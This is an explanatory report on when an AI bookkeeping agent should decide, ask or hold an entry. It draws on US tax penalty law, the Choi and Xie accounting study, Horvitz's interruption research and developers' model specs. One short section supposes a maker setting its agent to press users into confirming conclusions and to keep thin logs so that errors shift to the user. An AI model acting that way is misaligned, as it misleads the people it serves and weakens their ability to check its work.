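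More recent cases concern software that may itself have been at fault. Dealers Auto Auction, an Arizona company, bought a program to prepare the forms that businesses must file when they receive more than $10,000 in cash. The IRS found forms missing and charged the company $118,140. According to Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025), the Tax Court rejected the IRS's argument that a software malfunction could never be reasonable cause. But the company still lost because it couldn't establish what had gone wrong and had no evidence of how it had installed the program or trained its staff. Ling, in *LLC lacks reasonable cause for information reporting failures*, adds that the program produced 116 forms in 2016, down from 212 two years earlier, and that the court thought the company should have noticed the drop.

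Jiaxing Huang has a better argument, because the program's advice was wrong. When her parents abroad gave her money to buy a house, TurboTax advised that gift recipients don't report anything. Recipients do have to report large foreign gifts, and the IRS initially assessed more than $91,000 in penalties for her late forms. In *Jiaxing Huang v. United States of America* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed her reasonable-cause claim to proceed. The judge relied partly on a screenshot of the advice, her inexperience and how quickly she filed the forms once she learned about them. The ruling establishes only that her argument is plausible enough to be heard.

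The Tax Court was stricter in a later case, *Beacom v. Commissioner*, decided in August 2026. A couple had let TurboTax carry a tax credit forward each year and had no records of where it came from. They lost the $11,057 credit and paid a 20% penalty. The court held that tax software is not a professional adviser, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *The Perpetual Burden of Carryover Substantiation*.

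Courts often repeat a statement from an earlier case that tax software is only as good as the information one puts into it. That doesn't describe an agent well, because an agent finds and enters the information without the user. But the user can still read the return, and a photographer who never looks at it is in much the same position as the Busches.

### Whether an AI agent can be an adviser

The regulation defines advice as the analysis or conclusion of "a person, other than the taxpayer". The tax code's definition of a person includes companies but not software, so the photographer would have to argue that the agent's conclusion counts as its maker's. The maker probably denies in its terms of service that it gives tax advice, which makes that argument harder. The photographer would then have to prove that the agent was competent, perhaps from its test results, and that relying on it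 was as reasonable as relying on a professional.

Wood (2026), in *IRS Waives Penalties For Reasonable Cause*, says the Taxpayer Advocate Service considers reliance on AI advice unlikely to be reasonable unless a tax professional has vetted it. But on its own page, the Service advises people only to verify the advice and to get professional help if they need it. Mock and Shurtz, in *The TurboTax Defense*, want the Treasury to issue detailed rules on when reliance on software is reasonable, which would also help with AI advice.

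Until such rules exist, a human expert's answer has a legal value that the agent's lacks, even if the answers are identical. If a tax lawyer who knows all the facts advises that the photographer's assistant is a contractor, and the IRS disagrees, the photographer can cite that advice to contest a penalty. An agent should consider this protection when it weighs the expert's fee against the risk of deciding alone.

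The United Kingdom's "reasonable care" rule puts less weight on who gave the advice. A taxpayer who took reasonable care owes no penalty for an inaccurate return, and HMRC, the UK tax authority, must show that the taxpayer was careless. In the US, once the IRS makes its initial case for a penalty, the taxpayer has to prove reasonable cause. The UK penalty for a careless error is up to 30% of the lost tax, but HMRC can suspend it for up to two years on conditions meant to prevent a repeat. For a business whose AI agent made the error, a sensible condition might be that the agent ask about every large unexplained deposit.

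### What the maker owes

Section 7701(a)(36) of the US tax code defines a tax return preparer as a person who prepares all or a substantial portion of a return for pay, or employs others to do so. Someone who provides only typing, copying or "other mechanical assistance" isn't a preparer. That exception fits a program that adds up the user's figures well, but it doesn't fit an agent that decides whether a deposit is a loan, because under the regulation a person who gives advice directly relevant to the "characterization" of an entry counts as having prepared it. In 1985 rulings, the IRS treated some suppliers of computerised tax services as preparers when their programs made substantive tax decisions.

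There is therefore a good argument that if an agent fills in the whole return, its maker is a preparer. But the IRS treats returns that people complete with retail software as self-prepared, and the maker could point out that the user approves the return before filing. If the agent only advised on the $9,000 deposit, its maker probably wouldn't be a preparer, because the regulation disregards advice from someone who doesn't sign the return when the items involved total less than $10,000.

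If the maker counted as a preparer, it would owe at least $1,000 for each return on which the agent took an unreasonable position, or at least $10 million if the agent did so for 10,000 freelancers. But the penalty would go to the Treasury, and the photographer would still owe the $540.

The photographer would have to rely on the maker's guarantee to get that back, and it may cover less than it seems to. Intuit, the company behind TurboTax, has long promised to pay penalties and interest that result from a calculation error in the program. H&R Block has made a similar promise for arithmetic errors in its software, up to $10,000. Mistaking a job payment for a loan isn't a calculation error, so neither promise would cover the mistake about the deposit. Intuit's guarantee is broader when one of its human experts gives the advice or signs the return.

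Outside tax, a Canadian tribunal has held a company liable for what its chatbot told a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly after his grandmother's death, that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal disagreed, seeing no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

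The Tax Court, by contrast, expects users to check what the software gives them. The two positions are compatible because Moffatt sought compensation from the company that had misled him, while Lam and Huang disputed penalties with the government. A photographer could owe the IRS a penalty and still have a good claim against the agent's maker. However, the tribunal's decision doesn't bind any American court, and software terms commonly limit the maker's liability to roughly what the customer paid.

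Tax authorities may also face the question of who pays when their own systems are wrong. California's sales tax agency began using generative AI in August 2025 to help its staff answer taxpayers. In *Experts Urge Caution as State Tax Agencies Deploy Generative AI*, Hollingsworth (2025) asks whether people who follow bad advice from such a tool will have to pay penalties.

### How liability changes what the agent asks

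These rules affect how often a maker will want its agent to ask. Let s be the share of the loss that the maker bears, and k the cost of a question to the maker, mainly from annoyed customers who cancel. The maker gains from a question when

(1 − p) × s × L > k,

whereas the user gains when (1 − p) × L > c. If the maker bears none of the loss, s is zero and no question is ever worth asking. A silent decision about the deposit still costs the photographer an expected $135, but it costs the maker nothing.

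Making the maker pay for every loss can lead the agent to ask too many questions. Suppose a question takes $5 of the photographer's time but costs the maker only $1 in lost business. The agent will ask about the $38 café charge because the expected loss of $2.28 is more than $1, and the photographer will spend $5 of time to prevent $2.28 of expected loss. The two thresholds match only when k = s × c, meaning the maker bears the same share of the cost of asking as of the loss. A firm that took on all the liability for a fixed price could do this by crediting the customer $5 for each question.

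A guarantee that covers only penalties and interest creates a different bias, even if it extends to wrong classifications. If the agent records a real loan as income, there is no penalty, so the maker pays nothing towards the photographer's $2,700 overpayment. The safest policy for the maker is to have the agent record every doubtful deposit as income. Even if the agent estimated a 50% chance that the deposit was a loan, the maker would have no financial reason to let it ask, and the photographer's expected overpayment would be $1,350. Competition may not correct this, because people rarely find out that they have paid too much tax.

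The maker can also use questions to escape liability. If its guarantee excludes errors in information the user provides, it has a reason to get the user to confirm the agent's decisions, so that any errors count as the user's. The agent might display "Confirm that this deposit is non-taxable" above a Yes button. The photographer knows who sent the money but not how the tax code defines income, and presses Yes. On the earlier figures, recording whatever the photographer says has an expected cost of $275. But a maker that had been covering every loss would cut its own expected cost from $135 to almost nothing by asking this question.

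The question could also hurt the photographer in a dispute with the IRS. A taxpayer who relies on an adviser must have supplied accurate information, and the photographer's Yes now looks inaccurate. The agent should instead ask for facts that the photographer knows: who sent the money, whether there is a signed agreement, and whether any of it has been repaid. A fair guarantee would likewise make the user responsible for wrong facts and the maker responsible for the conclusions its agent draws from the facts.

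### What a record of the question is worth

Suppose the agent asks those questions and keeps this note:

"March 14: The user received $9,000 on February 2. A cousin mentioned 'the loan' in a text, but invoice 31, still unpaid, is for the same amount. I asked who sent the money and whether there was a signed agreement. The user said the cousin sent it and uploaded an agreement dated January 30, with repayments from June. The client confirmed by email that it hasn't paid invoice 31. I recorded the payment as a loan."

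The agreement and the client's email are the evidence that the money was a loan, and the note can't replace them. The note helps if the IRS decides the money wasn't a loan, perhaps because the cousins never kept to the repayment schedule. The photographer can then show that somebody noticed the conflict, that the photographer answered with facts and a document, and that the tax treatment was based on that answer. This is evidence of effort, which is the most important factor under the regulation.

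In a January 2026 case, a couple argued that deposits in their bank account were charitable donations they had passed on to other people. They had no records from the time to support this, and the Tax Court upheld both the tax and the penalties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tax Court Upholds IRS Ruling, Finds Couple Liable for Unreported Income, Penalties* (2026).

If the log contained only "user approved, March 14", the photographer could prove that someone had clicked a button that day. The log wouldn't show whether the screen had mentioned the unpaid invoice, or whether the click had approved one deposit or 400 entries. The Tax Adviser describes a case that taxpayers lost because they couldn't establish that they had adequately reviewed the return someone had prepared for them. A logged click wouldn't establish adequate review either, because it looks the same whether or not the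 user was careful.

A full record can also count against the user. If the agent had written "probably income, because the amount matches invoice 31" and the photographer had insisted it was a loan without producing any document, the IRS could use the note as evidence of negligence. That seems right, because the photographer would have ignored a clear warning. The agent's maker might also prefer logs with little detail, because they make it harder for a customer to prove what the agent got wrong.

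So the photographer needs a copy that doesn't depend on the maker. Huang had her own screenshot of TurboTax's advice, but the Beacoms lost their paper returns in a 2008 flood and couldn't retrieve the earlier data from TurboTax. An agent that asks about the deposit should save the question, the answer and its reason in the photographer's own files, next to the loan agreement.

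## How accountants respond to AI confidence scores

Some bookkeeping programs show a confidence score beside each entry they suggest, and a person then accepts or changes the entry. A low score should prompt that person to check the entry, but checking helps only if they know enough to correct a mistake. The main study of how accountants use these scores is Choi and Xie's *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), published in the *Journal of Accounting Research* in 2026.

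Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT worked with a San Francisco company whose software connects language models to bookkeeping systems, as Resourceful Finance Pro's *AI in Accounting* describes it. The software's main jobs, according to Choi and Xie, in *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, an early summary of the project, are classifying transactions, reconciling accounts and recording accruals. (An accrual records income or a cost in the month it belongs to, even if the money moves later.)

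### What changes when accountants use AI

The researchers surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. The accountants reported on three consecutive workweeks, including the clients they saw, the hours they billed and how they spent their time, as the Journal of Accountancy's *Calculating AI's impact on CPAs* explains. A blog post that quotes the 2025 working paper at length, *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), gives the main differences between those who used AI and those who didn't. The AI users:

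- supported 55% more clients a week;
- spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, if they used AI extensively;
- sorted transactions into 12% more separate ledger accounts;
- finished the close, the month-end work of reconciling and finalising the books, 7.5 days sooner.

The 55% refers to how many more clients they worked on in a typical week. CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025) notes that the number of unique clients didn't differ significantly. An accountant with 20 clients, for example, might work on 14 of them in a week instead of nine. The 8.5 points are a share of the whole week, about 3.4 hours in 40, so someone who used to spend ten hours a week on data entry would save about a third of that time.

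The researchers treat the more detailed ledger and the faster close as signs of better reporting, but neither measures how many entries are wrong. If the software moves the photographer's $38 café charge from "meals" to "client meals", the ledger becomes more detailed even if there was no client. An accountant who accepted every suggestion without reading it would also close the books faster, even if some of the suggestions were wrong.

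These are also only correlations. Accountants and firms chose whether to use AI, and those that did may already have been better organised. Choi and Xie (2024) originally registered the project as a randomised controlled trial, which would have dealt with this problem. By April 2025, the updated registration relied on the software company's data and added an experiment with set accounting tasks. The experiment would assign 50 accountants to work with AI and 50 to work without it, by coin flip, while 200 others would only answer a survey. In a pilot, the accountants with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately, according to the working paper as quoted in the blog post. So there is some experimental evidence that AI helps with categorising, but none yet that it causes the faster close or the extra client work.

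### Who steps in when confidence is low

CFO Dive reports that, in the study, experienced accountants stepped in more often than junior ones when the software's confidence was low. The evidence on what juniors do instead is weaker. Murray (2025) writes in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff*, Stanford's article on the research, that they are more likely to accept suggestions at face value, even ones flagged as uncertain. But in the passage CFO Dive quotes, the researchers say only that juniors "may" follow the software despite a low score, or may make too little use of its suggestions.

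MIT Sloan quotes the researchers' concern that accountants in general, not only junior ones, tend to follow the AI when it suggests diverging categories for an uncertain transaction.

The university articles give the direction of the difference between senior and junior staff but not its size. The study did measure how the tasks accountants give the software vary with experience. According to the blog post, an increase of one standard deviation in experience was associated with 6% more use of AI for categorising transactions and 3% less for accruals. Experienced accountants seem to trust the software with simple work and keep more of the hard work for themselves. These differences are small and don't measure how many errors a senior accountant would catch.

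A count of the AI suggestions that accountants changed includes good suggestions they replaced with bad ones. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, point to earlier experiments in which auditors were reluctant to take advice from AI, and warn that an extra checkpoint could lead people to reject sound advice. Similarly, in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, clinicians who saw low AI confidence agreed with the system less and took longer over the diagnosis, but their performance fell slightly.

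The researchers suggest that experience matters so much because senior accountants may be better at interpreting the scores. Another possibility is that juniors understand a low score but trust their own judgement even less. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023) describes a chess study in which players' confidence in themselves predicted how much they relied on the AI, while their confidence in the AI didn't. If the same is true of accountants, a more prominent warning won't help a junior who has no better answer.

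### A flag is worth as much as the person who gets it

Suppose the software reports 60% confidence that a $2,000 purchase is deductible. At the 30% tax rate used earlier, a mistake costs $600, so posting the entry without review has an expected cost of 0.40 × $600 = $240. The table compares this with flagging the entry for review, using invented figures for the reviewers' time and error rates.

| Who gets the flag, and what they do | Time | Chance of error afterwards | Expected cost |
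|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the software posts the entry | $0 | 40% | $240 |
| Senior accountant checks it | $15 | 5% | $45 |
| Junior accepts the suggestion | $5 | 40% | $245 |
| Junior picks an answer by guesswork | $5 | 50% | $305 |
| Junior passes it to the senior accountant | $20 | 5% | $50 |

Flagging an entry is slightly worse than not flagging it if the junior then accepts the software's suggestion, because the check takes time and changes nothing. But if the junior is less likely than the software to be correct, they are right to accept the suggestion rather than guess. The fault is in the screen's design, which offers only "accept" and "change". Adding an "I don't know" button would save $195 on this entry.

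Users of consumer agents usually know less bookkeeping than junior accountants. If the photographer's agent displays "Equipment, 60% confident", the photographer can't tell whether 60% is worrying or what the alternative would be. Choi and Xie's survey included no ordinary consumers, so it offers no direct evidence on how they respond to a low score, but there is little reason to expect them to do better than the junior accountants.

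The photographer does know things that no accountant knows. If the $2,000 went on a camera lens and the agent's confidence is low because the receipt has a gift message, the agent can leave out the percentage and ask, "Who has the lens now?" The photographer can answer that easily, and can't simply agree with the agent because the question doesn't reveal which answer it expects.

Huang and colleagues propose a similar safeguard for professionals, in which the accountant records an estimate before looking at the AI's output. They haven't tested whether it improves judgement, and they point out that an accountant may become attached to a wrong first estimate. It also takes time on every entry, so it would suit the $2,000 lens better than the café charge.

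An agent needs to know which accounts it is choosing between to ask a good question. *AI explained* (2025), a guide for accountants from CPA.com, describes how a typical classifier assigns a probability to each account in the ledger and picks the most likely one. Suppose the top account has 48%. A screen that shows only this figure hides how the other 52% is distributed, which affects what the agent should ask. If a second account has 45%, one question will probably settle which is correct. If the 52% is spread over thirty accounts, the agent can't tell what the transaction was and should ask an open question, such as "What was this for?"

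A classifier like this can choose only from existing accounts, so it can also give a high confidence score to a poor match. If the photographer's ledger has no account for loans, the software may put the $9,000 deposit under "photography income" with 97% confidence because every other account fits even worse. Language models can suggest new accounts, but Huang and colleagues observe that the likelihood a model gives to a piece of text isn't the probability that an accounting conclusion is right. Both kinds of number need checking against past results before anyone uses them as confidence scores.

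### One score for each field

An entry usually requires several decisions, and the agent may be confident about only some of them. For example, when a landlord with two apartment buildings receives a $4,800 invoice from an electrician, the agent has to identify the vendor, the building and the ledger account.

| Field | Suggestion | Confidence | Who or what could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Harbor Electric | 99% | The name printed on the invoice |
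| Property | 14 Elm Street | 65% | The landlord, or the electrician |
| Account | Repairs | 92% | An accountant, given a description of the work |

If these figures are accurate, the chance that the whole entry is right is between 56% and 65%, depending on how often the errors occur together. A reviewer who saw only a single score of about 60% would know that something is doubtful but not what, and might recheck the vendor's name, which is almost certainly correct. Showing the average of the three scores, 85%, would be worse, because it would make the entry look fairly safe.

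Separate scores show the reviewer where to look and let the agent ask the right person each question. The landlord knows which building the electrician visited but may not know the legal difference between a repair, which a landlord can deduct at once, and an improvement, whose cost must be spread over many years.

PredictAP is commercial software that assigns invoices to accounts. It sends invoices to human reviewers based on separate confidence scores for vendor, property and account, according to the Northeastern University essay, whose author works with the company. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit system that stores a score with every value it extracts from a document, so auditors can set stricter thresholds where the risk is greater.

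Many programs use one confidence threshold for everything. The accounting software company Docyt sends any item with less than 90% confidence to an accountant by default, though customers can change the figure. If we apply a 90% threshold to each field of the electrician's invoice, the software will ask about the building but not about the account.

The agent should probably ask about the account, even though it is 92% sure of that, rather than the building, of which it is 65% sure. The landlord owns both buildings, so choosing the wrong one hardly affects the total tax, and a bookkeeper can move the entry later for about $10. The expected loss is 0.35 × $10 = $3.50, less than the $5 cost of a question. But recording an improvement as a repair could lead to interest, a penalty and a fee for amending the return. If those come to $400, the expected loss is 0.08 × $400 = $32, well above the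 cost of asking.

Fields can also depend on each other. According to the Northeastern University essay, the right account may vary with the vendor or the property. If the Elm Street building were undergoing a major renovation, the electrician's work there would be more likely to count as an improvement. Knowing the building would then help determine which account to use, so the $5 question about it could be worth asking after all.

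### How many flags are enough

Choi and Xie observed how accountants responded to the confidence scores that one company's software showed them. They didn't vary how many entries the software flagged, so a designer can't tell from their results whether accountants received too many flags or too few. A firm could test this by randomly assigning its accountants to review either every entry below 80% confidence or every entry below 95%, then having a senior accountant recheck a random sample of entries from both groups. The firm could then compare the cost of the remaining mistakes with the cost of the extra review time.

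Most firms will judge confidence scores by how often reviewers change flagged entries. If a junior accountant changes only three in 100, the scores may be too low, causing the software to flag too many entries, or the junior may have accepted the other 97 without checking them. If the software treats accepted suggestions as confirmed, it will give higher scores to the kinds of entry it gets wrong and stop flagging them.

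The time reviewers take offers a partial remedy. The Northeastern University essay suggests that software could treat a long look at a prediction as a sign of doubt. By the same reasoning, an acceptance after two seconds is poor evidence that anyone checked the entry. Firms should also have someone senior recheck a few of the flagged entries that juniors accepted, as well as the entries the software posted without asking.

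## Asking at once, holding the entry, or asking at month-end

A bookkeeper who can't identify a payment can put it in a suspense account, a temporary ledger account for entries whose treatment is still open. They can then ask the client about it later, together with other unclear entries, instead of guessing or phoning right away. An AI agent can do the same. The expected-cost rule compares deciding with asking, but how much a question burdens the user depends heavily on when the agent asks it.

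### How a bookkeeper holds an entry

Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction in two accounts. When money reaches the bank, one half of the entry shows the increase in the bank balance and the other half shows the reason for it, which the bookkeeper often doesn't know.

Fit Small Business' *What Is a Suspense Account?* gives the example of a therapy practice that receives $500 on February 1 with no client name or invoice number. The accountant adds $500 to the bank account and $500 to a suspense account. On February 15, Jane Doe confirms that she made the payment, so the accountant takes the $500 out of suspense and subtracts it from what she owes.

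The photographer's $9,000 deposit could go through the same steps:

1. On February 2, the agent records $9,000 in the bank account and $9,000 in suspense. The bank balance is now right, and the ledger doesn't yet say whether the money is income or a loan.
2. The agent attaches a note with the reasons for its doubt: the cousin's text, invoice 31 and the lack of a loan agreement in the photographer's email.
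3. It keeps watching for evidence. If the client pays invoice 31 later in February, the deposit was probably something else.
4. In mid-March, when it closes February's books, it sends the photographer a single list of questions that includes this one.
5. The photographer uploads a loan agreement on March 14. The agent moves the $9,000 from suspense to a loan account and saves the answer.

Holding the entry also lets the rest of the work continue. AccountingCoach describes an accountant who has to record a large batch of entries by a deadline, one of which has no account. The accountant puts that amount in a suspense account, finishes the batch, and asks the company's controller about it later.

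Some bookkeeping programs provide an "Ask My Accountant" account for this purpose, and The Writing Accountant (2014), a bookkeeper's blog, also mentions "Ask Client" accounts. An agent should keep both, because the photographer can't answer questions meant for the accountant, and the accountant doesn't know who was at the café.

### Act, ask or wait

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out much of the theory behind this choice in two papers from 1999. One of them, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking, depending on which option had the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

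Suppose the right action scores 1, the wrong action scores 0, and asking scores 0.8 because the user gets the right result but has to answer a question. If the user wants an appointment with probability p, filling one in has an expected score of p, and doing nothing has an expected score of 1 − p. Asking is best when p is between 20% and 80%. If the user is busy and asking scores only 0.6, asking is best when p is between 40% and 60%. If asking scores less than 0.5, LookOut should never ask.

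LookOut could also do part of a job when it wasn't sure of the rest. If an email suggested a meeting but gave no clear day, the program opened the calendar at the right week and let the user choose the day. Horvitz's principle was that doing less, but correctly, saves the user from undoing mistakes. A suspense entry follows the same principle, because it records the half of the transaction that the agent knows.

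The second paper, *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* by Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, is about whether a computer should tell its user about a new email now or let the user find it later. The harm from interrupting depends on what the user is doing, which the computer can only estimate. The harm from waiting is the harm per hour of delay multiplied by the number of hours before the user would have looked anyway. The computer should interrupt if waiting would do more harm.

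For example, an interruption might cost the photographer $18 during a shoot and $2 while answering email. If the agent gives each a 50% chance, the expected cost of interrupting is $10. If the next list of questions is 14 days away, a question that loses 50 cents of value a day would lose $7 by then, so it can wait. A question that loses $1 a day would lose $14, so the agent should interrupt. But if the calendar shows a shoot this afternoon, the cost of interrupting rises to $18, and the agent should wait at least until the evening.

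### Twelve questions or one list

Suppose the photographer needs 10 minutes to get back into other work after an interruption and one minute to answer each question. Answering twelve separate questions takes 12 × (10 + 1) = 132 minutes. Answering all twelve in one list takes 10 + 12 = 22 minutes. The list saves 110 minutes, worth $110 at $60 an hour.

The time saved depends heavily on the 10 minutes, which is an assumption. If the photographer needs only two minutes to resume work, twelve separate questions take 36 minutes and the list takes 14. If the photographer is already doing paperwork, the list may save almost no time.

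Studies of real users suggest that an agent should measure how disruptive its interruptions are instead of assuming it. Horvitz added timing code to LookOut and recorded how long several people spent on an email before opening the scheduling tools themselves. They waited longer with longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut delayed its offers of help to match. The delays lasted seconds, and they show when people are ready for help, not how long they take to recover from an interruption. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a review of research on phone alerts, describes a survey by Rosenthal and colleagues of how phone users felt about interruptions in different situations. Their feelings varied, so one user might not mind interruptions at work, while another might find them very disruptive. An agent could start with 10 minutes and adjust the figure for each user.

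Batching also changes which questions are worth asking. We earlier assumed that a question costs $5. We now put the cost at $11 for a question sent alone and $1 for one added to a list the agent is already sending. The agent's expected loss on the $38 café charge was $2.28, so asking about it is worthwhile at $1 but not at $5. The confidence level below which the agent should ask about this charge rises from 56% to about 91%.

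A list can still get too long. A photographer who opens a list of 80 questions may close it or click through without reading. Horvitz and colleagues let the burden of an alert grow with the amount of information in it. They also warn that adding up the value of each message overstates the total when several messages are about the same thing. The agent should therefore ask one question about fifty charges from the same café.

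### What waiting costs

Asking now costs $10 more than putting the question on the next list, because the photographer has to get back into other work. So the agent should ask now if waiting for the list would cost more than $10.

One reason not to wait is that the user may forget. If there is a 50% chance that the photographer will still remember the café visit at month-end, the question is worth 0.50 × $2.28 = $1.14, just above the $1 it costs to ask. If the agent saves all its questions for the end of the year and that chance falls to 20%, the question is worth 46 cents and the agent should not ask it.

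Waiting also increases the risk that a receipt gets lost. Suppose the photographer has a 5% chance of losing a paper receipt within a month, and that losing it means losing the deduction. If the deduction for a $200 tripod saves $60 in tax, a month's delay has an expected cost of 0.05 × $60 = $3, so the agent can wait to request a photo of the receipt. For the $2,000 lens, the expected cost is $30, and the agent should ask today.

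The $9,000 deposit is the largest of these amounts, but the agent can wait to ask about it. The agent estimates a 5% chance that it was a loan, and a mistake about it would cost $2,700. Even if the photographer also had a 5% chance of losing the loan agreement before the list goes out, the expected cost of waiting would be only 0.05 × 0.05 × $2,700 = $6.75.

That changes when a tax deadline approaches. American freelancers generally pay tax in instalments during the year, with the first due in mid-April. The agent can't calculate that payment properly until it knows about the deposit.

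Waiting to ask about the photographer's assistant can cost money. Social Security and Medicare taxes take 7.65% of an employee's pay, and an employer who doesn't withhold this can be liable for it. For an assistant who earns $500 a week, that is $38.25 a week. If there is a 30% chance that the assistant is legally an employee, waiting four weeks has an expected cost of 0.30 × 4 × $38.25 = $45.90. The agent should therefore ask about the assistant before the next payday.

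A payment that hasn't gone out yet needs different treatment, because recording it in a suspense account wouldn't bring the money back once it was sent. Suppose a supplier's $3,000 invoice arrives with new bank details, and there is a 2% chance that they belong to a fraudster. Paying without asking has an expected cost of $60, so the agent should hold the payment itself and ask at once.

An agent can also ask too early. The laptop deduction depends on how much the photographer uses the laptop for work over the whole year, so an answer in February would mostly be a guess about the next ten months.

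| Item | What the agent does meanwhile | When it asks |
|---|---|---|
| $38 café charge | Records its best guess and marks it as inferred | On the next monthly list, never alone |
| $9,000 deposit | Holds it in suspense | On the next monthly list, then again before the April tax payment |
| Laptop | Records the purchase as equipment | At year-end |
| Assistant | Records the payments already made | Before the next payday |
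| Invoice with new bank details | Holds the payment | At once |
| $20,000 film-making course | Records the payment and leaves the deduction open | Before filing, when the photographer can choose whether to claim it |

### A question that takes a minute to answer

Whether the photographer can answer in one minute depends on how the agent words the question. If the agent writes "Please clarify the transaction of February 11", the photographer has to find the transaction, work out what is unclear and guess what kind of answer the agent needs. If that takes five minutes, a list of twelve such questions takes 70 minutes instead of 22.

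A better question includes the facts, the options, the amount at stake and what the agent will do if it gets no reply:

"On February 11 you spent $60 at Harris Camera. I've recorded it as printer paper for the business, like your last three purchases there, which saves about $18 in tax. Was it printer paper, equipment, or something personal, or don't you remember? If I don't hear from you, I'll leave it as printer paper."

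The photographer can deal with this in a few seconds. LookOut similarly filled in an appointment that the user could correct, which is usually quicker than starting from an empty form. If the user didn't respond to a question, LookOut displayed an apology and disappeared after a while.

But the proposed answer makes it easy to agree without thinking, which was the trouble with the junior accountants who accepted low-confidence suggestions. An $18 mistake may be a fair price for a quick reply. For the deposit, the agent should ask for facts and leave its own guess out:

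"On February 2 you received $9,000. Who sent it, and what was it for? Could you attach any agreement or invoice for it? About $2,700 in tax depends on the answer. I'll hold the entry until you reply, but I need to know by April 10 to work out your next tax payment."

The agent should also treat silence differently in the two cases. If the photographer ignores the question about printer paper, the agent has learned nothing, so it should still mark the entry as inferred, not confirmed. If the photographer ignores the one about the deposit, the agent should ask again.

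### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) tells models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published the following March, OpenAI explained that it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their real-world effects. A bookkeeping agent would therefore fall short of the Spec if it asked about every vague receipt, or if it paid a doubtful invoice without asking.

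OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should now state its assumption or ask, rather than decide silently, when something is unclear or sensitive or an action is costly. One of the Spec's examples is an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user first if the bank details have changed. Stating an assumption suits the printer paper, because the photographer can correct the entry later.

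KIberblick also reports two rules that affect how an agent should reuse answers. The model should distinguish its own inferences from what the user said, and it shouldn't treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says so. If the photographer answers "That was a client" about one café visit, the agent shouldn't apply the answer to the other 49.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI has moved the rule about controlling side effects from the "root" level, which users can't change, to the "user" level, where they can explicitly override it. A photographer could presumably tell the agent to pay all invoices without checking. A separate root-level rule requires a model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. An agent that suspects it is working on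 a practice ledger should therefore still be careful with the payments.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle hard cases. The example of the changed bank details looks like one of these, since almost anyone would check. The Spec would be more useful to a bookkeeping agent if it included a case like the café charge, where the right choice depends on whether a list is going out anyway. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

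Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's equivalent document, a constitution for its Claude models, as emphasizing character and virtue more than rules. Anthropic says in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous.

### How often agents stop to ask

In the same study, Anthropic analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks and users interrupted it in 7.1%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

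Anthropic also had Claude classify its reasons for stopping. The most common, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Claude stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13% of cases, and to get approval before acting in 11%. So Claude already gives its users options fairly often, though the study doesn't measure how long people took to choose.

One would expect an agent with some sense of its own uncertainty to ask more questions on harder tasks. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. To find out, someone would have to check what happened after each question and look for places where Claude should have asked but didn't.

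In data from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approved fewer actions individually but interrupted more often, which suggests they were watching the work and stepping in when necessary. Claude Code's users mostly write software and can run the code to see if it works, but a photographer has no similar test for whether a deposit is a loan. Anthropic expects this change to happen more slowly in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. A bookkeeping agent therefore can't rely on its user to interrupt at the right moment.

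In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic judged only 0.8% irreversible. Bookkeeping is probably similar, since an agent can correct nearly any ledger entry until someone files the return. The agent can hold most entries or record them provisionally, and ask immediately only about payments and filings.

### Entries that nobody clears

One objection to holding entries is that it only postpones the mistake. The QuickBooks Wizard, a bookkeeping podcast, complains that too many business owners use "Ask My Accountant" as a digital shoebox. They put charges they can't identify there to sort out later and never do, and at tax time the missing details can cost them thousands in deductions.

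The objection is right about entries that stay on hold until the return is due. In the earlier example of 200 charges of $30 each, guessing would misstate the tax by $180. If the agent instead holds them all, nobody answers, and the return leaves them out, the photographer loses every valid deduction. If 180 of the charges were for business, the photographer would overpay by 180 × $9 = $1,620, nine times the error from guessing.

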